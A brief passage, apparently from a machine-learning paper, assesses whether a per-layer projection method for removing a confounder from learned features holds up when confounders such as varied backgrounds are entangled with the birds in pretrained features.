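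The method's theory assumes that the confounder is concentrated in one direction per layer, while the task is spread over $r_T$ directions. With enough data, the projection removes the whole confounding part and at most about $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the useful part, or a quarter if $r_T = 16$. A coloured square might fit this assumption, but varied backgrounds probably do not, because Darbinyan and colleagues found them closely entangled with the birds in pretrained features.
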